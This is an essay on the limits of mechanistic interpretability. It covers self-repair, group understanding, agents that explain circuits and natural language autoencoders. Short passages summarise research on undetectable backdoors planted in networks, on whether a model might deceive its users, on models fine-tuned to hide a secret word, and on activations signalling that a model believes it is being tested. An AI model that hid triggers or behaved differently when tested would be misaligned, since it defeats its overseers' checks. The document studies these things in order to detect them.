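Someone who cannot keep a whole network in mind might still be able to answer any question about it, given enough time. In the discussion under Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argues that people could not do this either. The commenter appears to work at Google DeepMind, since a reply contrasts that company's approach with OpenAI's.

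The commenter first considers a person who can answer every question about a system without handing the question to another system. A person could not do this because the network contains too much of the world's detail, which is much the same reason that Lillicrap and Kording give. The commenter then considers a person who looks up only the details relevant to each question. To be certain of an answer, this person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again requires knowing the rest of the network.

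When researchers disable the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation in models of several families and sizes after ablating single attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete, varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshot, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

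The commenter also mentions negative heads, which lower the score of the right answer. In studies of narrow tasks, one of these heads in GPT-2 small looked like a source of mistakes. Later work on a wider range of text showed that it mainly stops the model from copying words too readily. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head makes that word less probable.

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can hide a trigger in certain simple networks so that no efficient test will detect it, even with full access to the weights and training data.

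The objection is more serious for some questions than others. We can usefully answer "Which part of this network usually handles quotation marks?" even if there are exceptions we haven't discovered. But a single exception would make "no" the wrong answer to "Will this network ever deceive its users?" The commenter considers settling for strong arguments that fall short of proof, but self-repair and negative heads have made the commenter less optimistic about them.

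A mathematician in the same discussion asks whether researchers might be able to explain a network on every small region of its inputs but have no single explanation that covers all the regions. They could then answer each question, but only after working out which region the question belonged to.

### Who has to understand

Perhaps no single person needs to understand the whole system. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom would not have known how their colleagues got particular numbers. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or a group can know something that none of its members knows.

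A group could cover far more of a network than one person. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. If one person spent ten minutes on each feature, reading examples and choosing a name, the task would take about 2,800 working years. A collaboration as large as the biggest in particle physics could do it in roughly one year.

Physicists can divide an experiment among themselves because they designed its parts and know how the parts connect. Nobody designed the division of labour inside a trained network, and self-repair means that a specialist in one attention head may have to study many others. Understanding is also harder to share than knowledge. A physicist can accept a colleague's measurement on trust, but trusting that a colleague understands a circuit doesn't explain how the circuit works. When a team divides the work, De Regt's requirement that a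 theory be intelligible to the scientists who use it still applies to each member's part and to how the parts fit together.

Some computations are also too long for any group to follow. A network with 32 billion weights does about 64 billion multiplications and additions for every token, which would take a person about 2,000 years at one a second. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to people who don't know all its relevant steps, and essentially opaque to people whose nature prevents them from ever knowing all those steps. His definition covers only the relevant steps, and nobody needs to check every multiplication to understand how Nanda's network adds numbers, because the trigonometry shows what the multiplications accomplish.

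When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, mathematicians had to decide how much of a computation to follow themselves. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the proof in which a program checks every logical step.

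People can follow the strategy of the four colour theorem's proof and leave the individual cases to a computer, though many mathematicians feel that the proof still doesn't explain why four colours are enough. People might come to understand a general AI system in the same partial way. But the theorem is an exact statement, and its proof has a short strategy for dividing the problem into cases. Researchers have no exact version of a claim such as "this model is honest", and no short strategy for dividing up the problem of proving it. The Alignment Research Center's attempts to derive a network's accuracy from its weights at least start from an exact claim.

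### Leaving the explanation to AI

Lillicrap and Kording mention that more capable AI systems might understand networks that people never could. If AI will understand itself before people do, it may seem pointless for people to work on a theory. Simon and colleagues give three replies:

1. Theory is already useful and will become more so, so the work will pay off soon.
2. AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and in isolation. During a transition, breakthroughs will more likely come from scientists who work with AI.
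3. People will have to oversee AI systems unless they trust the systems to police themselves, and they need a theory they can read to do so.

The forecast that scientists will stay involved could prove wrong if AI progresses faster than expected, but the argument from oversight would still hold. If only an AI understood a network, people would have to trust the AI's account of it, and that AI might be one of the systems they wanted to check.

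People who rely on an AI's explanation still have to understand it, so the explanation still has to be compact. But an AI could search a huge network again for each new question and report only what is relevant. This would make understanding on request more practical, provided people could check the answers. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) calls for checks on the mechanism itself, since a model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong.

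### Agents that explain circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested automated explanations on 84 circuits whose workings were already known. Each circuit started as a short program that software had converted into a transformer. Other researchers had then retrained these transformers to make their weights look more natural while keeping the circuits in place. In one circuit, a feed-forward layer marks every "x" in a text, and an attention head averages the marks up to each position. For "a x x b", the marks are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the averages are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

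An agent receives the circuit and a few inputs and outputs. For each part, it runs measurements, proposes a role and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the proposal fails the test, the agent tries another. At the end, it assigns each part one of five role labels and describes the whole task. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four different language models.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
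|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 parts share one label and an agent that always chose it would score 44 per cent. The written descriptions are a harder test. Two language models graded each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. On a sample, these grades agreed well with those of human judges.

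The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their measurements. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, because the test plan was incomplete, the code crashed or the results were inconclusive. The Claude agent correctly explained eight of the ten parts of a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers and that nobody had designed to be readable. However, people had already located this circuit and the other 84, which had only about two parts on average.

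Researchers usually don't know the correct explanation of a real network, so they compare an agent's explanations with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this for six circuit analyses, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations came fairly close to the experts'. But it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results in one prompt.

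Claude could also recite the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, including the exact heads, without any experiment. To see whether it was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70 per cent of the mixture was shuffled, so it was relying at least partly on the evidence. It stayed accurate with less shuffling, which could be due to memory or to a pattern still visible in the results.

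The experts' answers had problems as well. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in a small model called Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent could not find this pattern consistently. On 150 pieces of ordinary text, the head gave most attention to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. Anyone grading the agent against the published label would have marked it wrong.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't need an expert answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well a grouping puts interchangeable heads together, from −1 to 1. For the circuit about Mary and John, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The check can show that two heads belong together, but not that the agent's description of their job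 is correct.

### Descriptions in plain English

Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in 2026, describe a model's activations in ordinary English. They use two networks made by modifying the model. A verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor estimates the activation from the description alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to Qwen3-8B. There, the verbalizer produces eight descriptions of each activation during training, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method trains it towards those that give the closest reconstructions.

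*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the reconstruction error helps researchers assess how much of the activation the text retains. But a description can identify an activation without describing it accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were still better at sorting them into categories. The same paper cites evidence that the descriptions rely heavily on invented quotations from the input.

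A verbalizer might also guess the text the model is reading and paraphrase it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion, and one of its tests uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Several of these models can read the same message, so a paraphrase of it can't reveal each model's secret word.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took the difference between the activations of a model fine-tuned with a secret word and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models. In some cases the method revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning before the model had produced any tokens. It detected emergent misalignment less well than the best existing methods, but better than a method that used only outputs.

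The secret words are a good test because researchers know the right answer. A description such as "the model believes it is being tested" is much harder to confirm. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the usual checks don't establish it, because an activation that only represented an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark would produce the same results. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare realistic tests with artificial-looking prompts that aren't tests and see which of the two activates the supposed belief.
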